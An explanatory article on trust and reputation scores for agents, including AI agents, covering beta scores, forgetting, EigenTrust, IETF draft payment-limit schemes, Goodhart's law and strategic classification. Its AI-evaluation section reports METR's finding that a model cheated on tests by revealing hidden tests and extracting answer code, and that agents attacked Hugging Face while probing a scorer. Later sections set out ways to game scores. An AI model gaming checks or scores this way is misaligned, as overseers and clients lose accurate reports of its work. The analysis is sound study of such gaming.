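# Trust scores under gaming: Goodhart's law, trust velocity and anti-gaming measures in reputation systems

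## How a trust score is computed and used

A trust score is a number that a platform or network computes from an agent's record to help others decide how far to rely on that agent. The agent may be a seller on an auction site, a firm, a computer in a file-sharing network, or an AI system acting for someone. The person or organisation that controls the agent and gains from its work is the principal, and anyone who reports how a dealing with the agent went is a rater. Trust scores are useful when people don't know each other and can't easily rely on the courts. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) points out that strangers who trade online often cannot tell which country's law covers the deal, and that a lawsuit can cost more than the goods. A public record of past conduct helps buyers judge a seller and gives the seller a reason to behave well.

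Auction sites such as eBay brought the first reputation systems to the web. Designers of file-sharing networks adopted the idea in the early 2000s, and developers now propose trust scores for AI agents that hire one another and spend money. A high score brings business, so some agents try to raise their score instead of improving their conduct. How easily they succeed depends a good deal on how the score is calculated.

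### Trust and reputation

*Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of trust. "Reliability trust" is the probability A assigns to B doing what A needs. "Decision trust" is A's willingness to depend on B in a given situation. For example, a sensible person would refuse to climb down from a third-floor window on an old, worn rope in a fire drill, but would use the same rope in a real fire if there were no other way out. The rope is equally likely to hold in both cases, but the alternatives are different. A trust score can at best provide the probability, so whoever relies on the agent has to consider the stakes separately.

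Reputation is what the community at large can see about a person. It influences trust but doesn't determine it, since someone with private experience of a person may trust them despite a bad reputation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, makes much the same distinction for AI agents. It defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as the private threshold a delegator sets for a particular task, so an agent with an excellent history can still fall short of the threshold for a dangerous task. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) uses a separate term, trustworthiness, for the quality in the agent itself that all these systems try to measure. Gaming a score means raising or maintaining it without becoming more trustworthy.

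Trust and reputation are specific to a context, which a single score tends to leave out. Schlosser, Voss and Brückner (2006) point out in *On the Simulation of Global Reputation Systems* that a reputation for expertise in computer science doesn't show whether someone pays their bills. Their example of a system that ignored context is eBay's, which at the time combined a member's ratings as buyer and seller and didn't consider the value of the goods.

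### From identity to decision

Suppose a small firm runs an AI agent on a task marketplace, where the agent's account is its identity. A client gives the agent a task (the interaction) and afterwards marks the result good or bad (the report). The marketplace adds the report to the agent's record, uses a formula to compute a score from the record, and publishes the score. Other clients use it to decide whether to hire the agent. In this example, the agent has completed 98 tasks, all successfully, and clients with high-value work will hire it only while its score stays above 0.90.

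In Schlosser and colleagues' terms, a collector gathers the ratings, a processor applies the formula to them, and an emitter passes the result to whoever asks for it. eBay does all three itself, but in a file-sharing network the members may have to do them for each other.

Most of the research focuses on the formula, but errors in the earlier steps carry through to the score. Jøsang and Ismail assume that the system authenticates everyone and that nobody can change identity, and they leave the problem of name-changing to others. They also note that people often don't bother to report, and that negative reports are especially hard to get. For AI agents, some of the reporting could be automatic. Tomašev and colleagues describe a tamper-proof ledger that records, for each task, whether the agent finished, what resources it used, whether it met the deadline and kept to its constraints, and the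 delegator's subjective judgment of the output's quality.

### The beta score

The crudest formula adds one point for each good report and subtracts one for each bad report. An agent with 90 good reports and 10 bad ones then scores 80, which beats an agent with 70 good reports and no bad ones. Under this formula, an agent can cheat regularly and still raise its score, as long as cheating is a small enough share of its business.

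Jøsang and Ismail start from statistics. Treat the agent as a coin with an unknown probability p of success, and suppose that before any evidence every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After r good and s bad outcomes, the probability distribution over p is the one that statisticians call the beta distribution, with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. Its mean is the beta score:

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

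In effect, every agent begins with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a newcomer scores 1/2. Seven successes and one failure give 8/10. The marketplace agent, with 98 successes and no failures, scores 99/100. No record reaches 1. An agent that has succeeded at its only task gets a beta score of 0.67, whereas a plain percentage would rate it the same as the marketplace agent. A newcomer needs nine successes in a row to pass the 0.90 line, since the eighth brings it to exactly 0.90 and the ninth to 0.909.

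The score is the mean of the distribution, so a client who sees only the score cannot tell how much evidence it is based on. One success in two tasks and 100 in 200 both give 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 0.22 in the first case and 0.035 in the second.

In the full system, a rater can score a partly satisfactory job as half a point positive and half a point negative. The operator can also weight reports by transaction value, so that many small deals don't outweigh one large one. Without these weights, a $5 task moves the score as much as a $5,000 task.

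The beta model represents each party's behaviour by a single probability, p, that never changes, which is why ElSalamouny et al. (2009) call it static. Suppose a faulty update makes the marketplace agent fail every task from tomorrow on. After nine failures its score is 99/109, or 0.908, and it still qualifies for high-value work. The tenth failure lowers the score to exactly 0.90. By then, ten clients have received failed work from an agent whose score was above 0.90 when they hired it.

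### Forgetting

The usual remedy is to let old evidence fade. At each new outcome the system multiplies the accumulated totals by a forgetting factor λ, a number between 0 and 1, and then adds the new outcome:

r′ = λr + x  and  s′ = λs + (1 − x)

Here x is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. With λ = 1, all past outcomes keep their full weight, and with λ = 0, only the last outcome counts. The score formula does not change.

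Forgetting makes the score respond faster to bad news, but it also limits how much good news can count. Even in an unbroken run of successes, r can't exceed 1/(1 − λ), because fading eventually cancels what each new success adds. The calculation for the marketplace agent follows.

| Forgetting factor λ | Score after 98 successes | Highest score any agent can approach | Failures in a row until the score is no longer above 0.90 |
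|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 0.954 | 0.955 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.857 | 0.857 | never above it |

If the forgetting factor λ is 0.875 or lower, no agent can pass the 0.90 threshold, so an operator has to choose λ and the threshold together. Jøsang and Ismail ran the same kind of calculation on 25 good reports followed by 25 bad ones. With a lower forgetting factor, the score settled sooner after the reports turned bad, and at a less extreme value.

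The quicker reaction also hurts honest agents. At λ = 0.90, one failure lowers the marketplace agent's score from 0.917 to 0.833, and the agent then needs sixteen successes in a row to get back above the threshold for high-value work. An honest agent that randomly fails one task in fifty would be below the threshold more than a quarter of the time. With no forgetting, the same agent's score would settle near 0.98, and it would keep its high-value work.

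### The moving average

Many systems skip the two running totals and keep only the score S, which they nudge toward each new outcome:

S′ = (1 − a)S + a·x

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how far each new outcome moves the score. With a = 0.1, a single failure lowers an agent's score from 0.99 to 0.891. An outcome k interactions back has a weight of a(1 − a)^k, so with the same a, it has less than half its original weight after seven more interactions.

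This rule is closely related to the beta score with forgetting. Once a record is long, the total r + s settles at 1/(1 − λ), and the plain ratio r/(r + s) then changes exactly as a moving average with a = 1 − λ does. The beta score also includes a pair of imaginary outcomes, which pull it toward 1/2 and produce the ceiling in the table. A moving average has no such ceiling and can gradually approach 1. But it doesn't give newcomers a meaningful score, because their score depends on the starting value the operator picked. With a = 0.1, a newcomer who starts at 0.5 needs sixteen successes to pass 0.90, and one who starts at 0.8 needs seven.

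### EigenTrust: weighting the raters

So far every report has counted the same, whoever made it. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina weighted each rater's reports by the rater's own score, to help members of file-sharing networks avoid peers that send fake or corrupted files. This is circular, since each score depends on other scores, but a computer can find a solution by recalculating the scores repeatedly.

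For example, in a network of three peers, each peer counts its good downloads from each of the others, subtracts the bad ones, and sets any negative result to zero. It then divides each result by the sum of its results, so the shares of trust it assigns add up to 1.

- A has a balance of +6 with B and +2 with C, so A gives 0.75 to B and 0.25 to C.
- B has +5 with A and +5 with C, and gives 0.5 to each.
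- C has +4 with A and −3 with B. The −3 becomes zero, and C gives everything to A.

The division stops a peer from outweighing the others by reporting enormous numbers about its friends. All three peers start with a score of one third. In each round, a peer's new score is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the current score of the peer that gives it. In the first round, A gets half of B's third and all of C's third, for a total of 0.5. B gets three quarters of A's third, or 0.25. C gets a quarter of A's third and half of B's, which is also 0.25.

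| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| 4 | 0.422 | 0.328 | 0.250 |
| Limit | 0.421 | 0.316 | 0.263 |

The scores settle at 8/19 for A, 6/19 for B and 5/19 for C. They form the principal eigenvector of the table of shares, hence the name. B and C receive the same total of shares, 0.75 each, so a plain count would tie them. B scores higher because its shares all come from A, the peer with the highest score, while C gets most of its total from B. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, Kamvar and colleagues found that the scores stopped changing noticeably in fewer than ten rounds.

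With this calculation alone, a clique whose members praise only each other could accumulate the network's trust. The full algorithm therefore reserves a fixed part of every peer's trust for a few peers that the designers vouch for in advance, such as the network's founders. If C is the only such peer in the example and the reserved part is one fifth, the scores become 0.392 for A, 0.235 for B and 0.373 for C. C moves from last place to a close second without uploading any more files, so the scores depend heavily on which peers the designers choose. An attacker who can create identities at will is harder to defend against.

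The weighting also depends on an assumption, stated by Kamvar and colleagues, that peers who are honest about the files they supply are probably honest in what they report about others. Jøsang's distinction between functional trust, such as trust in someone as a car mechanic, and referral trust, such as trust in someone's advice about which mechanic to use, gives reason to be wary of this. A person can deserve the first without the second, but EigenTrust uses a single number for both.

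Its scores also differ from beta scores because they add up to 1 across the whole network. In a network of 1,000 peers, the average score is 0.001, and at most one peer could reach a threshold of 0.90. The scores rank peers but don't show whether any of them is good enough. The algorithm also treats a bad history the same as no history, so C's poor experience with B counts as if the two had never met.

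### What scores decide

In a file-sharing network, peers use trust scores to choose whom to download from. Marketplaces use them to rank and filter, so the marketplace agent loses the attention of the clients with the best work if its score falls below 0.90. Tomašev and colleagues propose also using scores to set how much freedom an AI agent has. Agents with little trust would work under caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while those with a high reputation would work with minimal intervention. For routine, reversible jobs, a score above some threshold could earn an agent standing permission to use ordinary tools and data. Much of a score's appeal is that a delegator can save money by checking trusted agents less. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, where the framework considers standing permission insufficient, an agent would get access for one task only, with a human's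 approval where appropriate.

Two proposals from 2026 turn such ideas into protocols. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. Each proposal has a single author, and the IETF has adopted neither. One is labeled "Standards Track", which means only that its author hopes it will become a standard.

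*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) describes a trust score from 0 to 100 that determines what an AI agent may spend. The score starts as the average of five components: whether someone has verified the agent's code against its specification, the share of its past transactions that completed without problems, how consistent its spending pattern is, how long it has been active, and how few anomalies it has on record. Each successful payment then adds half a point, up to a bonus of 30, and various problems subtract points.

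| Score | Limit per transaction | Limit per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | $0 | $0 |
| 20–39 | $10 | $50 |
| 40–59 | $100 | $500 |
| 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

An agent whose trust score rises from 79 to 80 qualifies for a per-transaction limit fifty times as high, though it must also complete a waiting period before promotion.

The other draft belongs to a proposed Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP). *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) separates an agent's identity from its conduct. A "trust tier" records how strongly the agent has proved its identity, for instance by showing control of an internet domain. The trust score, between 0 and 1, records conduct. An agent with a fully verified identity can therefore have a lower score (say, 0.30) than one that merely claims to belong to a company (say, 0.85). New agents should start between 0.40 and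 0.60, a range centred on the beta score's starting value of 0.50.

Hood deliberately leaves the formula open. He follows the example of credit bureaus, which keep their scoring methods as trade secrets but produce scores that lenders everywhere can read, and he invites existing bureaus to score agents. The draft names five ingredients (provenance, attestation of how the agent's software ran, behavioural history, reputation among peers, and compliance with policy) and advises issuers to let a bad result on the first two dominate the total. It still lists the calculation of behavioural history as an open item, for which a beta score or a moving average would be suitable.

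The party that reads an AGTP score decides how to act on it. Hood lists common patterns: accepting every request from agents above a threshold and sending the rest to a human, granting fewer permissions to agents with lower scores, or refusing to delegate work to agents below a threshold. He recommends a maximum score age of 24 hours for a read-only query, five minutes for an action that changes something outside the agent, and 30 seconds for a purchase. But issuers may take up to five minutes between refreshes even for agents that make purchases, so a purchasing agent's score would often be too old to meet the 30-second limit.

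The timestamp shows when the issuer calculated the score, but not how old the evidence is, so an agent that has been idle for months can present a score computed ten seconds ago. To account for idleness, Sharif subtracts ten points after 30 days without activity and thirty points after 90 days, then restores them when the agent resumes work.

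## Why a trust score becomes a target

Operators rely on trust scores because, in the records they have seen, agents with high scores behave better than agents with low ones. But most of those records date from before anyone had much reason to try to raise a score. Under Goodhart's law, such a pattern tends to break down once people act on it.

### Goodhart's law and its sources

The economist Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that two quantities move together, try to steer one by controlling the other, and find that they no longer move together.

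Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that the social scientist Donald Campbell arguably stated the idea before Goodhart. In Campbell's version, the more people use a number for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". A police department that has to show a high clearance rate (the share of recorded crimes it solves) could corrupt the statistic by leaving complaints off the books until it has solved them. It could corrupt both the statistic and the police work by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other burglaries, including some he didn't commit.

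Most people know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Writers often credit this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (2009), first published in 1997, comments on the spread of performance audits in British universities. This wording makes a stronger claim than Goodhart did, because he predicted that an old pattern would fail but left open whether an equally useful one would replace it.

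### The argument and its premises

For trust scores, the popular version of the law depends on four premises:

- A higher score brings an agent benefits.
- The score is an imperfect proxy: it stands in for trustworthiness, which nobody can observe directly, and the two don't always agree.
- Some actions raise the score at less cost than becoming more trustworthy would.
- Agents or their principals find those actions and take them.

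If all four are true, scores rise while conduct stays the same, and clients who rely on the old pattern hire the wrong agents. But any of the four can be false or only partly true.

A higher score brings benefits almost by design, since a score that affected no decisions would have no purpose. The size of the benefit depends on the agent's current score. In Sharif's payment draft, the payment limit rises fiftyfold when an agent goes from 79 to 80, but an agent that goes from 61 to 79 gets no increase. The temptation to game the score is therefore strongest just below a threshold.

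The score is also an imperfect proxy. Raters often don't bother to report, and a single number can mix small jobs with large ones. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that any inexact measure must diverge from its goal among the highest scorers.

It is less certain that gaming is easier than improving. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example where it clearly is. Studies have found that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school chose students by how many books their parents own, parents could buy books that nobody reads, which is far easier than making a child a better student. For a trust score, the comparison depends on who produces the reports. Doing the task well may be the easiest way to earn a good report if the operator inspects every finished task closely, but probably not if the report is a click from someone the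 principal can pay.

Hardt and colleagues consider keeping the formula secret a weak defence against gaming, because the formula can leak and outsiders can often work it out from the decisions it leads to. They also note that some regulations require transparency. The best evidence that AI agents look for easy ways to raise a score comes from tests of their abilities.

### Evidence from AI evaluations

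*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studies language models that optimise an automatic score. It describes deliberate manipulation of the score as unlikely to appear in its results, because the models weren't capable enough, but warns that later models might be capable of it.

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) at which it succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic software setup, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its result. In another,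 it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts. Its usual method counts them as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because excluding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

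A time horizon isn't a trust score, and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Still, a gap of more than twentyfold shows how much a score can depend on the evaluator's ability to recognise cheating. The 11.3-hour figure still includes any cheating that went unnoticed. METR also says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, since they might have learned to hide it. The number of detected cheats is another proxy, so a fall in it could mean less cheating or better concealment.

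Agents' interest in how they are scored can also lead them well outside their assigned task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

### Four ways a score stops tracking trustworthiness

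A score can mislead even if no agent tries to game it. Manheim and Garrabrant use "Goodhart effect" for any case where optimising a proxy breaks its statistical relationship with the goal, and they distinguish four variants.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose 1,000 agents each have an 80% chance of succeeding at any task, and each attempts ten tasks. About 107 will succeed at all ten and get a beta score of 11/12, or 0.917. A client who hires only agents scoring above 0.90 will pick from these 107 and still get an agent that fails one task in five on average.

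*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for luck. The two imaginary outcomes in the beta score are meant as such a correction. It fails here because it is based on the assumption that agents' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, when they are all 0.8. An operator who knew that every agent had the same success rate could ignore the lucky streaks.

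The harm done by the noise depends on its distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the effect is weak, and picking high scorers still helps. If very large discrepancies are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a worse result. A reputation system that adds up points without limit could have this problem if a few agents collected huge amounts of false praise while most collected none.

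**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a pattern that holds for ordinary scores fails for extreme ones. On a marketplace, agents that complete 95% of their tasks may well be better than agents that complete 80%. But agents with thousands of tasks and no failures might mostly be ones that refuse difficult work. A client with a difficult job would then do worse by hiring from the top. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can be sharp and lies outside the range where anyone has data.

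In the **causal** form, the operator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose a marketplace notices that agents that reply quickly also do good work. Both happen because their principals have enough staff. The marketplace then gives every agent an automatic reply tool. Every agent now replies quickly, but the work is no better, and reply speed no longer shows which principals have enough staff. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* has a similar example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting for its score will then favour longer answers that are no better.

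In the **adversarial** variant, someone with different goals breaks the pattern. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In a marketplace, a principal could raise its agent's score by splitting jobs into smaller tasks. If the agent has done eight jobs well and two badly, its beta score is 9/12, or 0.75. Had it delivered each good job as ten small tasks, it would have 80 good reports and two bad ones, for a score of 81/84, or 0.964. The designer never considered the number of tasks per job, because nobody had a reason to change it before the score existed.

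An operator could fix the formula by weighting each report by the value of the task, but the principal will look at the new formula too and respond to it. A statistical correction works for luck because luck doesn't respond in this way.

### Scoring as a game

Hardt and colleagues model this response as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant, and call the problem strategic classification. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Contestant sees the rule and may change the features, at a cost. Jury wants to accept those who deserved it on their *original* features. Contestant wants acceptance, which raises the payoff from −1 to +1, so a change is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2.

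When gaming costs every agent the same, Jury can offset it by raising the acceptance threshold. Suppose clients want agents whose honest score is above 0.90, acceptance is worth $50 to an agent, and each added 0.01 costs $10 to fake. An agent will then fake up to almost 0.05 to be accepted. If the marketplace sets the threshold at 0.90, every agent with an honest score above 0.85 gets in. If it raises the threshold to 0.95, only those with honest scores above 0.90 get in, as clients want.

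Honest agents pay for this accuracy. An agent that deserves a score of 0.91 has to spend $40 on faking its score to get the 0.91 that an ungamed system would have given it for free. Jury's payoff doesn't include that cost.

The solution also depends on every agent paying the same price to inflate its score. An agent with an honest score of 0.86 that can inflate it by 0.01 for $5 will spend $45 to reach the 0.95 threshold. Another with an honest score of 0.92 that must pay $20 per 0.01 would need $60, so it stays out. Moving the threshold can't let the second agent in while keeping the first out.

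Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for what they call separable costs, where the cost of a change is a value assigned to the end point minus a value assigned to the start. The method needs only a sample of correctly labelled cases and a description of the costs. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time for large cases. They also tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and report that it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their cost estimate was wrong.

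*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes strategic classification as part of a larger problem, performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts, as when drivers read a traffic forecast and take another road. An operator can respond by repeatedly collecting new data and refitting its rule. If the rule stops changing, it is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best rule for the data people produce in response to it. Even then, the operator can often do better with a different rule.

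### Why relying less on a score can make it more informative

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker that wants to estimate quality from a number that people can manipulate. In a simple version of their model, each agent has a quality q and a bent for gaming g, which covers both skill at gaming and willingness to do it. The two are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The user of the score estimates an agent's quality as b times the score s, so b is the weight that decisions put on the score. A larger b makes gaming more worthwhile, and the score becomes

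s = q + b·g

When users give the score no weight (b = 0), nobody games it and it equals quality exactly. A user who looked at data from this case would conclude that the right weight was 1. But at b = 1, the score becomes q + g, and half of its variance comes from gaming.

The user's estimate is b·q + b²·g. Subtracting the true quality q and averaging the square gives the error:

(1 − b)² + b⁴

At b = 1 the error is 1, the same as for a user who ignores the score and treats every agent as average. If the user notices and refits, the best weight for the current data is 1/(1 + b²), or 0.5. Agents then game less, so the next refit gives 0.8, followed by 0.61, 0.73 and so on. The weight settles at about 0.68, where the error is 0.32.

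Frankel and Kartik show that the user can reduce the error by committing in advance to a lower weight. In this example, a weight of about 0.59 reduces the error to 0.29. The table splits each error into the part due to information that gaming hides from the user and the part the user adds by not making the best estimate from the data.

| How the user treats the score | Weight b | Error because gaming hides quality | Error from not using the data optimally | Total |
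|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Commits to a weaker response | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Refits until the weight is stable | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Takes it at face value | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Ignoring part of the evidence helps because even a small reduction in its weight makes every agent game less, which improves the data. At 0.68, the user is already making the best estimate from the data, so a small reduction does very little harm to the estimate. Going from 0.68 to 0.67 lowers the error from gaming by about 0.006 and adds less than 0.001 through underuse. Further reductions lower the total error until the weight reaches 0.59.

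The effect can change which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent has quality 1 and never games, while another has quality 0.35 and a gaming tendency of 1. At a weight of 0.68, the gaming agent scores 1.03, above the honest agent's 1. At a weight of 0.59, it scores 0.94 and falls below the honest agent.

The commitment is hard to keep because once agents game the score less, it becomes more reliable, and the best weight for the new data is 0.74. A user who adopts that weight will start the gaming again. Competition makes restraint harder, since a bank that relies less on credit scores than its rivals puts itself at a disadvantage. Frankel and Kartik therefore interpret the stable weight as a prediction of what a competitive market will do. Thousands of clients who each read the same agent's trust score are in a similar position.

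The issuer of the score may be better able to commit to a scoring formula. Frankel and Kartik describe related work by Ian Ball, in which an intermediary shares the users' interests and can commit to a formula but can't control what users do with the result. The independent scoring bureaus in Hood's draft are in roughly the same position.

In this example, commitment reduces the error by only about 9%. The gain can be much larger if low-quality agents are also the most inclined to game, which Frankel and Kartik find plausible for online sellers, since an unscrupulous seller may both buy reviews and cut corners on the product. In an extreme version of that case, using the stable weight is barely better than ignoring the score, while committing to the best weight leaves almost no error. If quality and the tendency to game are independent or positively correlated, higher stakes also call for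 a lower weight, because they lead every agent to game more.

Frankel and Kartik consider only rules that are linear in the score, whereas most trust systems proposed for AI agents use thresholds. An operator therefore can't work out the right spending limits from their result. But it does give a reason to be suspicious of a fiftyfold jump in the limit at a single point, which is a very strong response to a very small difference in score.

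### When a targeted score still works

In this model, gaming does damage because some agents are more inclined to game than others. If all agents were equally inclined, gaming would add the same amount to every score, and a user could subtract it. The old relationship between score and quality would no longer hold, as Goodhart predicted, but the score would measure quality as well as before.

Economists have a more general objection to the popular wording. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, people work to raise a signal because others reward it, and the signal still works, provided that raising it is easier for those who have the quality than for those who lack it. Frankel and Kartik accept this, noting that under Spence's condition the decision-maker can match every agent's treatment perfectly to its type, so committing to a weaker response to the signal can't improve the result.

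Suppose an agent needs 30 good reports to qualify for work that will bring it $500. A competent agent can do each job well at a cost of $10, so it spends $300 and qualifies. An incompetent agent would have to hire help at $25 a job, or $750 in total, so it doesn't try. Reaching the target therefore still proves competence, even though everyone knows what the target is.

If the incompetent agent's principal can get false reports for $5 each, the agent can qualify for $150, half of what the competent agent paid. The signal then fails because the cost of qualifying depends on access to false reports as well as on competence. So an operator who calls its score a costly signal has to show that the score costs bad agents more, which high costs alone don't show. The signal in this example also doesn't reveal intentions, since a competent agent that plans to cheat later pays the same $300 as one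 that doesn't.

### Gaming and real improvement

Hardt and colleagues, like Frankel and Kartik, assume for simplicity that effort spent on the score never makes the agent any better. This assumption suits unread books better than it suits most work. Hardt and colleagues judge each decision against the agent's original features, so if a poor agent responded to a rejection by learning to do the job properly, accepting it would count as a mistake. Frankel and Kartik contrast their approach with a 2019 model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which effort can also produce something the decision-maker wants.

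The same action can be gaming or improvement, depending on its effects. If a score counts missed deadlines, an agent may start finishing work sooner. That's an improvement if clients need the work quickly and its quality holds up, but it's gaming if the agent saves the time by skipping checks that clients won't miss until later. The score would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an operator has to know whether the action changes the conduct the score is meant to measure or only the score. Past correlations can't settle this because it's a question about cause and effect.

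Relying less on a trust score discourages gaming, but it also reduces the reward for agents that really improve. If the score mostly helps clients find agents that are already good, losing some of that incentive may not matter much. If the operator wants the score to make agents better, the loss could outweigh the gain in accuracy.

Skill at gaming may also be valuable in itself. A student who prepares well for tests may do better in later courses, and Frankel and Kartik show that their result still holds if the decision-maker puts a little weight on this ability, but can reverse if the weight is large. An AI agent that quickly works out how clients will judge its output may also quickly work out what they want. The argument is weaker for a trust score, because the same skill helps the agent hide bad work.

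### Four meanings of "Goodhart-resistant"

A designer who calls a score resistant to Goodhart's law could mean any of four things, and a system can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

Under the strongest meaning, no false report, extra account or other trick can ever improve an agent's position, even if the trick takes no money or effort. A useless score can easily meet this standard, because nobody can gain by gaming a rule that gives every agent 0.5. Anyone making a serious claim of this kind therefore has to state how informative the score remains and which tricks the proof covers.

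In a moving average where each outcome has a weight of 0.1, one false report can raise a trust score by at most 0.1. But twenty false reports in a row would raise an agent's score from 0.5 to 0.94, so a limit on each report doesn't protect the score from someone who can produce many of them.

Manipulation may raise a trust score but cost the agent more than the higher score is worth. *Agent-to-Agent Trust*, an undated post on the forum of Intuition, a vendor of reputation infrastructure, expects people to build agents specifically to farm reputation. One suggestion it makes for keeping Goodhart's law from ruining the metric is to make farming a damaging amount of reputation cost more than the expected profit from exploiting it. The post doesn't estimate either amount.

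This kind of resistance depends on the money at stake as well as on the formula. Suppose that faking a score costs $20,000 at any level. In Sharif's draft, an agent in the 60–79 band can spend at most $5,000 a day, so a principal that expected to be caught within a day would lose money. In the top band the daily limit is $200,000, and the same fraud would pay well. An operator can therefore lose this protection by raising the spending limits, even if the scoring formula stays the same.

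**The operator detects manipulation before it does too much damage.** How soon it must do so depends on the value of the tasks. Without forgetting, the marketplace agent kept its high-value work until its tenth failure. That delay puts $50 at risk on $5 tasks and $50,000 on $5,000 tasks. A $10,000 stake from the agent would easily cover the $50 loss, but only two of the ten $5,000 failures.

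## Ways of gaming a score, and how common they are

A principal who wants a better trust score can target the agent's identity, its behaviour, the reports about it, or the formula that combines them. Defending one of these often does nothing to protect the others. Checking passports, for example, won't stop a real customer from selling a five-star review.

### Identities

Sybil identities are multiple identities that one party controls and presents as independent. Creating them doesn't raise anyone's score by itself, but the party can use them as raters or as replacements for agents with bad reputations.

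Whitewashing means leaving a damaged identity and starting again under a new one. An agent gains from this whenever a newcomer's score is higher than the damaged score. With the beta score, an agent with three successes and nine failures scores 4/14, or 0.286, and needs six successes in a row to get back to 0.5, the score a new account starts with.

A principal can also steal or buy an account with a good record. The score then reflects the previous holder's behavior. Similarly, if a principal replaces the AI model behind an agent but keeps the agent's name, the score reflects the old model's behavior.

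### Reports

In ballot stuffing, raters who work for an agent's principal file false good reports about the agent. In bad-mouthing, raters file false bad reports about someone else's agent, usually a competitor's. The two can require very different numbers of false reports. Under the beta score without forgetting, an agent with 40 good reports and 10 bad ones needs 59 false good reports to get above 0.90, while ten false bad reports are enough to lower a competitor's agent with 98 good reports and no bad ones to 0.90.

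Bought ratings come from real, separate people whom the principal pays for a favourable report. The transaction being rated may also be genuine, so neither an identity check nor proof of purchase will expose the bought rating. In traded ratings, two parties praise each other. They may do so without any agreement, if each fears getting a bad rating in return for an honest one.

### Behaviour

An agent can also game its score when every report about it is true. The simplest way is easy-task selection, accepting mainly tasks that are likely to go well. Suppose agent A succeeds at 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and agent B at 99% and 80%. B is better at both, but A takes 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, while B takes 20 easy and 80 hard. On average, A ends up with a beta score of about 0.93 and B with about 0.83. Clients who require a score of at least 0.90 will therefore hire A over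 B, even for hard tasks.

A specialist should refuse jobs it would do badly, so turning down work isn't always gaming. It becomes a problem when a client uses a record of easy tasks to predict success at a hard one. An operator could compare agents only on tasks of similar difficulty, but it would need a measure of difficulty that principals can't manipulate.

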